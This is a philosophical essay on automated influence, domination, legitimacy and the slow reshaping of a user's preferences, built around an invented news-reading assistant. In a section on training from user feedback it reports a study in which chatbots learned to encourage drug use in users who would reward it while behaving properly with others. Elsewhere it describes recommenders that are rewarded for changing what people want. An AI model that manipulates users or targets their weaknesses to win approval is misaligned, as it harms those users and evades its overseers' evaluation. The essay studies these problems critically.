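Critics said similar things about advertising long before anyone could personalise it. In 1958, Galbraith compared the consumer to a man beset by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one moment and chamber pots the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Arrington answered such critics in 1982 by arguing that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. In a 1997 book that gathered a large body of evidence, Michael Phillips accepted that some advertising is manipulative but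 concluded that its critics vastly overestimated its power.

Arrington's case rested partly on a demanding idea of control. He held that to control someone's behaviour, a person must intend them to act in a certain way, cause them to do so, and intend to secure every condition the act depends on. Advertisers usually attempt much less. They connect a product with something people already want, such as looking young.

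By this standard, the reading assistant does not control anyone either. But the standard is too high to settle whether the assistant dominates her. The husband in Foucault's example did not secure every condition of his wife's actions, yet the law still left her in his power. Arrington and Phillips also wrote before feeds existed, so a more recent version of their scepticism is more useful here.

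### Value collapse instead of control

According to *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024), most critics of automated influence rely on what White calls the control argument. Automated influence is Benn and Lazar's term for using AI to analyse people's data and target interventions meant to shape their behaviour. The control argument is that well-designed apps capture people's attention automatically, that people cannot prevent this, and that losing control of one's attention for long periods is harmful. Some writers even call screens "digital heroin".

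White's first objection comes from psychology. The control argument assumes that people either direct their attention towards their goals or lose it to whatever is most conspicuous, such as a flashing banner. Research over the past fifteen years or so suggests that past experience, rewards and emotions also affect what people attend to, so an app's design alone cannot explain where their attention goes. People can also learn to ignore a distraction they have encountered many times.

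His other evidence is that targeted advertising works badly, and here he draws mostly on a 2020 book by Tim Hwang:

- When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44% of the people who saw them clicked on them. The figure is now below 1%.
- One report suggests that about a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or come from bots.
- In a 2009 study, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks, and most of the clicks came from people who were already loyal customers.
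- A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on those aged 20 to 40.

This is good evidence against the idea that companies can make people buy anything, but weaker evidence about the reading assistant. An advertisement appears next to something a person came to see, whereas a ranking determines which things she sees. She might ignore every advertisement and still read the top three stories. Clicks also don't measure all of advertising's effects, as White recognises when he discusses companies that advertise mainly to shape their brand's image. Only experiments on feeds and assistants themselves can show how strongly feeds and assistants affect people.

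The psychological objection is less convincing. If rewards and past experience direct attention, a habit that an app has rewarded for years might be harder to resist than a flashing banner. An experiment that White himself cites points this way. Participants learned, without realising it, to associate a colour with winning money. Later, when they had to find a different target, the colour still slowed them down, although it had nothing to do with the task. The effect was small and was observed in a laboratory. But people who are distracted by an irrelevant colour do not seem to be fully in control of their attention, even if nothing flashes at them.

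White still thinks automated influence can be harmful, and he places the harm in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture and value collapse. In value capture, a person starts with a rich and rather vague value, meets a simplified version of it, often a number, and lets that version guide her instead. Someone who buys a Fitbit to become healthier may end up caring about her daily steps, which don't measure how she sleeps or eats. A person who joins Twitter to make friends may come to care about followers.

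Value collapse can follow, because values affect what people notice. Once someone measures her health in steps, she has little reason or desire to pay attention to things that would show her what the number leaves out, though she could. What she notices then affects what she values, so the narrower value tends to sustain itself. White thinks this explains how automated influence can damage people's autonomy even if most advertisements fail and users could look elsewhere at any time.

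The woman's case fits this account only partly. The assistant gave her no score to aim for, so no number replaced her interest in politics. But the company did replace a rich idea with a number when it treated the length of her sessions as a sign of what she valued. White's account better fits the later stage of the change, when she was losing interest in the council and so had less reason to open the stories that might have revived it.

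White offers value collapse as an alternative to the claim that users lack control, but a structural theorist might welcome it. A person who could look elsewhere but no longer wants to resembles the contented people in Lukes's third dimension of power. White also accepts that influences too weak to change most individuals can have large effects across a population, so a few platforms may gain a lot of influence over what people count as health or success. He has a good case against describing users as helpless, but the republican account of domination doesn't depend on that description, since it counts the slaves of a kind master as dominated even though they can control their attention.

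### When a sceptic would concede domination

Foucault's account suggests that a sceptic should accept that a technology, or the company behind it, dominates its users if they cannot leave the relation, they cannot reverse it, and no other influences compete with it.

The woman can leave, and changing services would be a nuisance but far easier than getting a divorce in the nineteenth century. A sceptic would think differently if her employer required her to use the assistant, or if she needed it to deal with her bank and her doctor.

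Reversal is the company's weakest point. The woman's clicks affect her list, and if she opened every council story, she would probably get more of them. But clicking does not let her change the assistant's target, so it is a little like the wife's tricks. Unlike the student, who can appeal his mark to someone else at the university, she has nobody to appeal to about her ranking. A button that puts the list in date order would help a little, but she would gain more if readers could vote on the target or complain to a regulator.

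Rival influences are the best evidence against domination, at least at the start. Two years ago the assistant was probably one of several influences on the woman, along with a local newspaper, letters from her children's school and neighbours who complained about the council. By now she may have cancelled the newspaper and stopped following what the neighbours say. Competing assistants will not replace these influences if they all rank by session length, because they will all push her the same way.

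A sceptic would therefore have called the assistant's influence ordinary power on the day she installed it, even though the company could already change her list as it pleased. After two years, that classification is less clear. She has fewer reasons to leave and hears less that might give her one, though nobody has made leaving harder. If the newspaper closed and her neighbours got their news from the same assistant, a sceptic would find it hard to keep denying that the company dominates her.

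## The legitimacy view that asks who may shape a population, and how

A sceptic starts to worry about the reading assistant once the woman's neighbours get their news from it too. Legitimacy theorists begin with this wider use, because a company that barely affects any one reader may still have a great deal of power over a town. They ask who gave the company that power and what limits it. They consider power legitimate only when the right party holds it and uses it by a proper procedure for acceptable ends.

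### Wrongs to a person and faults in a structure

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, the philosophers Benn and Lazar (2021) use the term "automated influence" for AI-driven targeting based on people's data. It covers feeds, search results and recommendations as well as advertising. The influence may serve the ends of the person targeted, someone else's ends, or both.

They distinguish two kinds of objection to it. An interactional objection is that the practice wrongs a particular person by violating a claim she has, whether or not anyone else recognises that claim. A structural objection concerns how the institutions and incentives that grow up around the practice distribute power, knowledge and resources, and whether effects that are trivial for each person add up to something serious.

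The two also differ in how much they depend on public support. Abolitionists needed allies to end slavery, but slavery would have been wrong even if nobody had joined them. A campaign for a people's self-determination, however, hardly has a cause unless that people supports it. Benn and Lazar think many of the best objections to automated influence resemble the self-determination campaign. No individual has a claim of her own to a particular distribution of power, so people have to decide together which one they want. This argument does not require the idea that norms or systems themselves dominate.

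### Privacy and exploitation

Suppose a company learns from other people's data that certain music, podcasts and browsing habits often go with being gay. It then applies the pattern to a man who has revealed only his habits. Benn and Lazar reject the objection that the data are his, on the grounds that he and the service produced the record together. They also see nothing wrong with merely drawing a conclusion from properly learned facts.

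Asking users for consent would not help much. If one user in five shares everything, the company may learn enough to make the same guesses about the rest, so a user gains little by refusing. The structural objection is that such data are valuable enough to give companies a lasting reason to record more of people's lives. People then lose the space to act unobserved, and a few insiders can see what everyone else is doing. Uber, for example, once had a display called "God View" that showed where all its current passengers were.

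The argument about exploitation is similar. One user's data are worth almost nothing, so a user who exchanges hers for a free service does not seem to get a poor deal. Benn and Lazar compare users to millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw, with many duplicates. A collector buys a full set of pieces cheaply and then pays a great deal to assemble it. It is hard to say that he cheated any one seller.

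The sellers as a group have a better case. Together they supplied extremely valuable data, and they would surely have demanded more if they could have bargained together. Instead, the companies alone decide who profits from the data and which questions it is used to answer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, technology companies held location data that might have shown how the virus spread, but governments could get it only on the companies' terms.

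### Weak influence on many people

Benn and Lazar say that someone manipulates a person if he undermines her decision-making to change her behaviour, for instance by preying on her emotions, passing whims or mental shortcuts. They offer this as a sufficient condition, not a full definition. Like Klenk, they do not think manipulation has to be hidden. In their view, the manipulator overrides her will and treats her as a subordinate.

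Some online advertising meets this condition. An advertiser may tailor a message to a person's weaknesses, although advertisers did that long before the internet. Tailoring may be worse when it hides something, since a buyer might hesitate if she knew her neighbour had received a conflicting message about the same product. But most online advertising only matches products to likely customers. Recommendation systems are a stronger candidate because they affect what people believe and want, as well as what they can easily choose. Still, Benn and Lazar doubt that being addictive makes these systems much more manipulative than video games.

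They judge the seriousness of manipulation by how likely it is to succeed and how much worse the resulting choice is. On the evidence available in 2021, they thought targeted advertising rarely changed what any one person did, especially when the decision mattered to her. Even a changed vote does the voter little harm, because a single vote almost never decides an election. But they think people have suffered a serious wrong if what feeds and advertisements showed them has drastically changed their picture of the world.

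A sceptic could agree with nearly all of this. But Benn and Lazar also object to weak influences that add up across a group. They call this stochastic manipulation, and they worry mainly that it lets a few people sway whole populations.

They also think it damages trust. People tend to believe that online influence works on others but not on themselves. Benn and Lazar imagine a country where some citizens might be humanoid robots that a central controller can reprogram. Even if there were very few robots, nobody could be sure that a political opponent was arguing in good faith. The companies could disclose how well their influence works, but mostly don't. The complaint about secrecy is fair, but if suspicion alone harms democracy, critics who exaggerate the companies' influence contribute to the harm.

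### Ten million readers

In an invented example, ten million people use the same assistant, and all of them will vote in a referendum on a new school tax. The company that runs it starts ranking stories about wasteful schools slightly higher. This raises each reader's chance of voting no from 50% to 50.1%.

About 10,000 people (0.1% of ten million) who would have voted yes vote no instead. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, for a total of 20,000. If the tax would otherwise have passed by 15,000 votes, it fails because of the ranking.

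The 10,000 seem to have the most obvious complaint, yet nobody can identify them. Benn and Lazar also argue that each has only a weak complaint, because a low chance of success makes manipulation less seriously wrong. They think a failed attempt is almost as wrong as a successful one with the same odds. If a long shot that happened to succeed were as wrong as manipulation that was bound to succeed, then every reader whose vote stayed the same would have nearly as strong a complaint as someone whom a manipulator was sure to control, which is implausible.

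The claim about failed attempts is doubtful. Benn and Lazar accept that successful manipulation does the same damage to a person's autonomy however unlikely it was to work, and say that only the disrespect varies with the odds. If the damage matters, success should make a large difference, and the 10,000 may have real complaints that they cannot prove. A factory whose fumes give each of ten million people a one-in-a-thousand chance of illness has harmed the 10,000 who fall ill, even though nobody could have named them beforehand. A changed vote harms a person much less than an illness does, but in both cases low odds for each person do not reduce the harm to those affected.

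People who wanted the tax have a different complaint, even if they have never used the assistant. A company that no voter chose had far more influence over the result than they did. Lazar (2024) discusses a similar case in *Automatic Authorities* and says that such a party may have very little power over any individual but significant power over all of them together. On this view, people could object to that power even if the tax had lost by two million votes, because the next referendum might be close.

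### What power is for, how it works and who holds it

In his later work, Lazar asks when anyone may hold power of this kind. He starts from individual liberty, social equality and collective self-determination, the last of which means that people jointly shape the terms on which they live. Power over others tends to conflict with all three, even when its holder means well. Republican theorists say something similar, but Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, rejects their idea of freedom. He thinks it is impossible and undesirable to remove every possibility of interference, and prefers to assess the risk of wrongful interference. He also thinks "domination" lumps together problems that are easier to understand separately.

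Lazar holds that to justify power we have to ask what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who has the right to hold it. Good answers to some of these questions do not guarantee good answers to the others. Like Aytac, he is not satisfied by Facebook's Oversight Board. Its decisions are often reasonable and its procedures excellent, but he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because the company itself chose to create it. Similarly, Apple and Google decided during the pandemic that contact-tracing apps on their phones would protect privacy, even though this somewhat hindered public health officials. Lazar argues that the companies had no right to make that decision, even if they balanced the two interests correctly.

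One objection is that newspapers and campaign groups also sway elections, and nobody thinks they need a mandate. Lazar can reply that his strictest demands apply to governing, which means deciding, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A newspaper tries to persuade its readers, whereas a social media platform also decides which of its users can reach one another and on what terms. Lazar sees such design choices as a form of governance, and Jørgensen (2023), in *Comments on Seth Lazar's 'Algorithmic Governance and Political Philosophy'*, considers this one of Lazar's most important insights. The referendum case is less clear because a company that only recommends articles is more like a newspaper, unless so many people depend on it that its ranking determines what journalists write about and what the public discusses.

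Governing need not involve coercion. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where people spend most of their lives and where the software makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody there can steal or hit anyone, so the designers never have to threaten or punish. The inhabitants could still ask what entitles the designers to choose which acts are possible, so authority seems to involve more than the right to coerce.

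Pre-Emptopolis also lacks some protections that law provides almost by accident. Laws have to be public to work well, because people cannot follow rules they don't know about. People can also break a law, including openly as a protest. Software can steer people who don't know its rules and leave them no way to disobey. Lazar therefore wants designers to provide these protections deliberately. The people subject to a system should be able to influence its rules, understand how it applies them, expect consistent treatment, hold its operators to account and, if all else fails, resist. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) adds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether those in power are meeting these standards.

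Lazar applies the argument to AI assistants as well. Developers who train an assistant to refuse certain requests often say that they are aligning it with human values. He calls this governing the assistant's users, because it takes options away from them. Even excellent values would only settle what the power is for. He thinks the model also holds some of the power, since it has to interpret broad and sometimes conflicting principles with no person checking each decision.

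### Christiano on political equality

In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano explains why this kind of influence may affect some citizens more than others. He describes a form of manipulation aimed at a crowd, in which someone starts a process that exploits flaws in people's reasoning to lead them where they would not otherwise go. The process may work on only a small fraction of the crowd, and those people are not to blame for being manipulated.

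Most people can spare little time for politics and rely on others to keep them informed. Christiano illustrates the result with a simple model of employers and employees. Employers need to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they learn more by talking to one another. Employees in routine jobs with no union and no say in how their workplace is run learn little about politics at work, and neither do their friends. Their lack of information makes them easier to mislead, while richer people, whose interests often differ from theirs, pay for most political messages. So the people with more power to send political messages also tend to be better able to recognize misleading ones.

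His remedies include algorithms that show people a range of opinions, better schools in poorer areas, stronger unions and more democratic workplaces. He cites research finding that union members know more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs. But he calls his argument extremely speculative, and the example of the reading assistant suggests it has a gap. The woman followed local politics closely when she installed the assistant, so she should have been hard to mislead. Knowledge helps people judge what they read, but it may not stop them from losing interest.

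### If voters approved the influence

A legitimacy theorist can object to some influence even when a majority has authorised it. Suppose the town's elected council takes over the assistant and ranks news about the council's mistakes lower. Lazar holds that democratic authorisation weakens people's complaints about a ruler's errors, but only if the ruler follows proper procedures. The council fails that test if it hides what it is doing. Even if the council is open about the ranking, voters will find it harder to judge whether the council deserves their support, which undermines the authority it claims.

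Suppose a better-behaved council has a mandate and wants more residents to attend cancer screenings. It sends reminders when people seem lonely, because lonely people are more compliant. It publishes this method, hears appeals and lets anyone opt out. Many of us would still object, even though the aim is good and the procedure is fair. Lazar could say that an acceptable use of power must respect autonomy and avoid exploitative manipulation. That seems right, but then a theory of manipulation has to explain what is wrong with the reminders, because who authorised them doesn't.

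It is also unclear which body could authorise a service that operates across many countries. Benn and Lazar think that controlling automated influence would take more central power, and they trust neither the companies nor national governments with that power. They conclude by calling this a crisis of legitimacy, and they don't claim to have solved it.

### What complaint an individual has left

Critics might say that the view leaves out the person whose mind has changed. If the real problem is how society distributes power, she seems to matter only as an instance of it. Benn and Lazar can answer that social structures sometimes violate individuals' claims too. They think each person is entitled to private space, for instance, and constant surveillance takes it away.

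Lazar's later account gives the voter more grounds for complaint. Unaccountable power exposes each person under it to a risk of wrongful interference and places her below whoever holds it. She can object to both without proving that the power changed her vote. Christiano argues that every citizen has a right to the conditions she needs to take part in politics effectively, including a fair chance to become informed. He thinks people cannot be blamed for not seeking information they don't know they lack.

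These replies work well for politics but less well for private life. If an assistant gradually replaces someone's love of chess with a love of gardening, she can say that nobody authorised its maker to do that. But she could say the same if it had done the reverse, and she may feel that losing chess itself is what matters.

### The reading assistant and the town

If the woman were the assistant's only user, a legitimacy theorist would have fairly little to say about her case. She would still have no say in the ranking, but the company would have power over only one person's evening reading.

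When thousands of people in one town use the assistant, the company affects how closely residents watch their council. Fewer of them may notice a cut to the school budget, and a neighbour who has never used the assistant may find nobody to protest with. Getting people to read for longer is a poor reason to cause this. Steering them towards the budget would be a better aim, but the company would still be deciding, without asking anyone, what the town focuses on.

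Because the change is gradual, residents would need to see figures on how their reading had shifted over two years, as well as the ranking rule itself. If they had both, could vote on the rule and could easily opt out, a legitimacy theorist would have few objections left. The woman might still lose her interest in local politics, and the vote would not settle whether that was bad for her.

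## How to judge a slow change in what a person wants

Suppose the town gets to vote on the ranking, and the woman with the reading assistant still loses interest in the council. Whether that is bad for her depends on whose standards we use, and her own standards changed along with her interests. Republican theorists can avoid choosing a standard by asking who controls the ranking, and legitimacy theorists by asking who authorised it. But anyone who judges the change itself good or bad has to decide whose standards to use.

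Suppose we could offer her two equally prominent stories on any evening, one about local politics and one about a celebrity. Because the stories are equally prominent, her choice reflects what she wants and not what the ranking makes easy to find. In this invented example, the chance that she picks politics is 0.90 on the day she installs the assistant, and each week of the assistant's rankings multiplies that chance by 0.99. After *t* weeks it is 0.90 × 0.99^*t*. It falls to about 0.53 after a year, drops below one half in week 59 and reaches about 0.32 after two years.

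The largest weekly fall in her chance of picking politics on a given evening is only 0.009, in the first week. Over seven evenings she would pick it 6.3 times on average at the start and 6.2 times a week later, and ordinary variation would hide the difference. After two years she would pick it about 2.2 times in seven evenings.

### Sour grapes

In an old fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. He was criticizing forms of utilitarianism that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox stops wanting the grapes only because he cannot reach them, the fact that he is not frustrated is a poor reason to keep them out of his reach.

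Elster objected to only some adjustments to what people want. Someone who can't afford to travel may deliberately teach herself to enjoy her own town, whereas the fox in the sour grapes fable changes his mind without noticing. Elster also distinguished learning from what happens to the fox. A person who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the city will probably still prefer it when she could have either, but the fox would want the grapes again if he could reach them.

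The reading assistant fits this only in part, because the council stories never moved out of reach and the woman had no frustration to relieve. But she didn't notice the change either, and her contentment results from it. Elster's contrast with learning also suggests a test, in which the company would put council stories back at the top for a few months. If her interest returned, the ranking had probably been suppressing it. If it didn't, she might have learned her new taste, but the result would be the same if the assistant had changed her too thoroughly for the old interest to return.

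Later writers put more weight on what people have adapted to. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not think of this as a wrong until a government programme encouraged them to. She judges such cases against a list of central capabilities, the things every person should be able to do or be, including taking part in politics. Nussbaum wants people to have these capabilities but leaves them free not to use them. So a woman who could follow the council but prefers not to, at first sight, seems to have lost nothing on the list.

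Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) gives a narrower definition. A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up under better ones. Khader does not conclude that people with such preferences lack autonomy. A wife who eats less than her husband may be making the best bargain open to her, and outsiders should talk with her to find out. An evening of celebrity news hardly threatens anyone's basic flourishing, so Khader's definition would not cover the reading assistant. It might cover an assistant that had gradually persuaded an isolated user to stop seeing her friends.

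Nussbaum and Khader wrote about serious deprivation, where an outside standard is fairly easy to defend. Most of what a feed could change is less serious, and in those cases the natural alternative is to let the person judge the change for herself.

### Which of her selves should judge?

On the day the assistant is installed, the woman wants to follow local politics and would not choose to become someone who mostly doesn't. The assistant has not yet influenced her, which is a good reason to trust her judgement. But if we always let a person's earliest self veto later changes, nobody could legitimately outgrow what they once wanted.

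L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a further difficulty with relying on a person's earlier self to judge a change. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Paul's invented example is becoming a vampire, and her main real one is having a first child. Before the child is born, a woman cannot know what being its parent will be like, and afterwards she may value things she did not care about before. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this to technology, arguing that an AI that anchors people to their present values could block the experiences through which they grow.

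This is a weak defence of the reading assistant. The woman already knew what celebrity news was like, so she didn't make her earlier judgement in the ignorance that Paul describes. She also never faced a decision. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote in 2006 about "drifting", in which a person makes a series of small choices and sees only in retrospect that they changed the course of her life. A person who drifts has no occasion to think about the change beforehand, as someone deciding whether to have a child does.

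If we ask the woman each week, she approves of that week's change. In week 30, for example, her chance of picking politics is 0.67, and a list with slightly more celebrity news than last week's suits her about as well as last week's did. Her chance of picking politics changes by at most 0.009 from one week to the next. So she accepts 104 changes in a row and reaches an outcome she would have refused at the start.

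At the end of the two years, she approves too. She would now pick the celebrity story about two times in three, and she may wonder why planning disputes ever interested her.

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that takes account of how a desire arose. In a 1991 paper, he held that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and unimpaired. In later work, he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history. The test is attractive because it depends on her own response rather than an observer's view of what is good for her.

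If the woman learned that the company ranked stories to lengthen her sessions, she might be angry and go back to the council minutes, or she might not care. Much depends on how and when someone tells her. "We showed you more of what you kept reading" and "we moved the council down because it cut your sessions short" could both be true. On day one, a forecast that she would end up at 0.32 would probably make her refuse. After two years, she would judge the explanation by her new tastes. If reading short items for that time has also worn down her patience for thinking about this, Christman's condition that reflection be unimpaired is not met, though that would be hard to prove.

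*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites Richard Pettigrew, who suggests weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves together. If we treat the woman's chance of picking politics as the strength of her preference, its average over the two years is 0.56, so politics wins. If we count only the second year, the average is 0.41, and politics loses. The result depends on how much weight each self gets, and her selves would disagree about that.

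### Approval that the change produces

If the assistant had worked twice as fast, cutting her chance by 2% a week, the chance would have fallen to about 0.11 after two years. By then she would have been even more pleased with her list, so judging by her last self makes the stronger influence look better than the weaker one. Weighting all her selves equally doesn't remove this problem, because a faster change also creates more selves who like the result. At 2% a week, the two-year average falls from 0.56 to 0.38, so the company could make her later selves outweigh her earlier ones by changing her faster.

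*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for a similar process, in which a system gradually moves its users' wants towards what is commercially or politically valuable and then serves those wants, so that its own objectives look like theirs. A satisfaction survey would not detect this. Paul and Sunstein raised a related problem for nudging in 2019. Defenders say that nudges make people better off as judged by themselves, but that standard gives no clear answer when the nudge changes the person who judges.

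However, good influences also produce approval. Most people who learned to love reading at school are glad of it, and a recovered gambler is glad of his treatment. So the woman's approval is very weak evidence that nobody wronged her, rather than a sign that somebody did.

### A formal model of changing wants

Engineers face the same question when they write down what a system should maximise. The usual model has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scoring change. They add a set Θ of cognitive states, each of which includes whatever affects how a person evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state θ in Θ has its own reward function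 R_θ. The transition rule now gives both the next situation and the next cognitive state:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action and t is the step. In the formula, the system's action can change the person who will score its later actions. The problem is called normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best according to every state the person could reach. Someone then has to choose which state's scores count.

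In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to. Before he is influenced, he scores being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Afterward, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown one at 100. If each step is counted at the score Bob gives it at the time, three steps of leaving him alone earn 30, while three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total by showing him conspiracy theories.

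Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system can gain by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system may lock in her first tastes or make her later self miserable |
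| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her wants develop as they would have without the system | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at the current step, with no regard to later ones | Influence that pays at once remains, and the system becomes less capable |
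| Privileged reward | One chosen version of her, such as a better-informed one | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, none of whom may fare worse than if the system did nothing | Often doing nothing is the only choice left |

Several of these match the standards we have applied to the woman. Real-time reward is close to asking her each week, and final reward uses the judgment of her last self. Initial reward uses the judgment of the self who installed the assistant, which can be risky. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that optimizes initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind by chance.

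ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It accepts only behaviour that is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every possible self likes it at least as much as inaction, and then chooses efficiently among the options that pass. Mending the reading assistant's broken search box would probably pass. Moving the woman towards celebrity news would not, because her first self objects. But teaching a child to like vegetables might not pass either, and Kanwal and Tran (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026) think that in practice ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing.

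Better mathematics is unlikely to solve this, as a second example from the 2024 paper shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she feels energetic. Her scores and the effects of each action are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet any objective based only on these numbers must treat them alike. Any justification for treating them differently must come from facts the model leaves out, such as how the influence works or what conspiracy theories and exercise do to people.

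### Why training can reward changing people

A change like Bob's can happen without anyone intending it. Under some simplifying assumptions, a recommender trained to maximise clicks over a long period is maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the person wants when she clicks.

In another invented example, the woman reads for 20 minutes an evening while she cares about politics. If the assistant pushes celebrity news, she finds it dull and reads for only 15 minutes an evening for ten weeks. Then her taste changes, and she reads for 30 minutes an evening from then on. She loses 350 minutes of reading over the first ten weeks and then gains 70 a week, so the loss is made up by the end of week 15. A system trained to maximise her reading over eight weeks would not push celebrity news, but one trained to maximise it over a year would, because changing her taste adds 2,590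 minutes over the year.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two cognitive states, in which the change is predictable and permanent. If the system could earn a higher average reward after the change than the best it could earn without it, then over a long enough period it always does best by causing the change. It loses only a finite amount of reward during the changeover, while the extra reward keeps accumulating.

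Shortening the period over which a system optimizes does not reliably help, because it rules out slow influence but may encourage quick tactics such as clickbait. Clickbait gets an immediate click but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will use it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods.

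Chatbots are usually trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers after reading them. This resembles final reward, and an answer can score well either because it is good or because it won over the rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings from users, simulated by other language models, instead of ratings from paid raters. A chatbot talking to users with problems such as drug use learned to encourage the habit in those who would reward it for doing so. When only 2% of users would reward this, it learned to recognise them from details of their background and behaved properly with the rest. Using another model to filter out bad conversations during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

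This is good evidence that training can teach a model to find and exploit people's weaknesses even when nobody intends it. But it doesn't show slow change in what people want, because the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, and a model playing a user has no tastes of its own that could fade over two years.

### Not trying to influence

One response is to remove the system's incentive to change people. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, compare two ways to do this. They use causal diagrams, a tool researchers use to look for incentives to manipulate.

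The first is an impact measure, which penalises a system for moving a user's preferences away from where they would have been without it. But this also gives the system an incentive to hold those preferences in place. If the woman became interested in astronomy because a friend lent her a telescope, an assistant with this penalty might steer her back to the council.

The alternative is a path-specific objective, which would reward the assistant according to how a hypothetical reader it had never influenced would respond to its list. The assistant would have no reason to change the real woman or to stop her from changing, because her changed clicks would not affect its score. But it may still change her by accident, and Ward and colleagues accept that this method would not prevent echo chambers. That is a serious gap for slow drift, because the woman's complaint doesn't depend on whether anything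 was trying to change her.

They also mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, under which a system that doesn't try to influence preferences isn't manipulative. They give appeals to bias and emotion as examples of covert means. A commenter on their post disputed whether "covert" can mean anything objective, arguing that almost anything appeals to somebody's biases, so the label will depend on the person and on social norms.

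The commenter is right about appeals to emotion, which can be open. But whether influence is covert can depend on the person and still be a matter of fact. We could ask the woman what her assistant ranks for and compare her answer with the truth. The commenter prefers to define manipulation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket, roughly the statistical boundary between her internal states and the outside world. Secretly drugging her would clearly count, but everything she reads crosses that boundary too, so we would still need to say which crossings are infiltration.

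### Judging the process

If no self has the authority to judge the result, perhaps we should judge how the change came about. The researcher Nora Ammann develops this idea in her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She argues that people's values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes occur. She concludes that designers should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. For her, legitimacy depends on how the value changed, and she leaves aside whether the new value is good.

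Ammann gives the examples of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens patiently until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches what a recommender suggests and becomes obsessed within weeks. Ammann thinks the legitimacy of each change depends on how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By that measure, Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's has features of both. The woman with the reading assistant is most like Finley, except that she already had a settled interest that she could lose.

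This account is more promising than choosing one of the woman's selves, and it explains why Bob and Diana might deserve different treatment. But it has trouble with upbringing, because much of children's education is legitimate even though they do not direct it. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and names parenting and education as cases she still has to work through. People also sometimes agree to a process they cannot stop halfway, such as residential treatment for addiction. Their agreement beforehand seems to make the process legitimate, as continuous control does in Daniel's case.

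A company could seek this kind of agreement by asking new users how much influence they want. Their answers would differ. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence its users, and some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". But the agreement people give when they sign up still reflects only the first self's judgement, unless they can renew or withdraw it later.

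In a harder test, the change runs the other way. A second woman starts out reading about celebrities, and the assistant uses the same method to turn her into a keen follower of the council. If only the process matters, we have to judge both cases the same way. I expect many readers to resist this because they think the second woman's new interest is better for her or for the town. They may be right, but then they are judging the result. It is sensible to ask separately whether the company treated each woman badly and whether she is better off. The company treated both equally badly, though one of them may still be better off for it.

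The process standard also needs an addition to deal with gradual change. The first woman could have scrolled down to the council stories in any week of the two years, but she lost the wish to. So besides being able to change course, a person needs a fair chance to notice how her wants are changing while she still cares about it.

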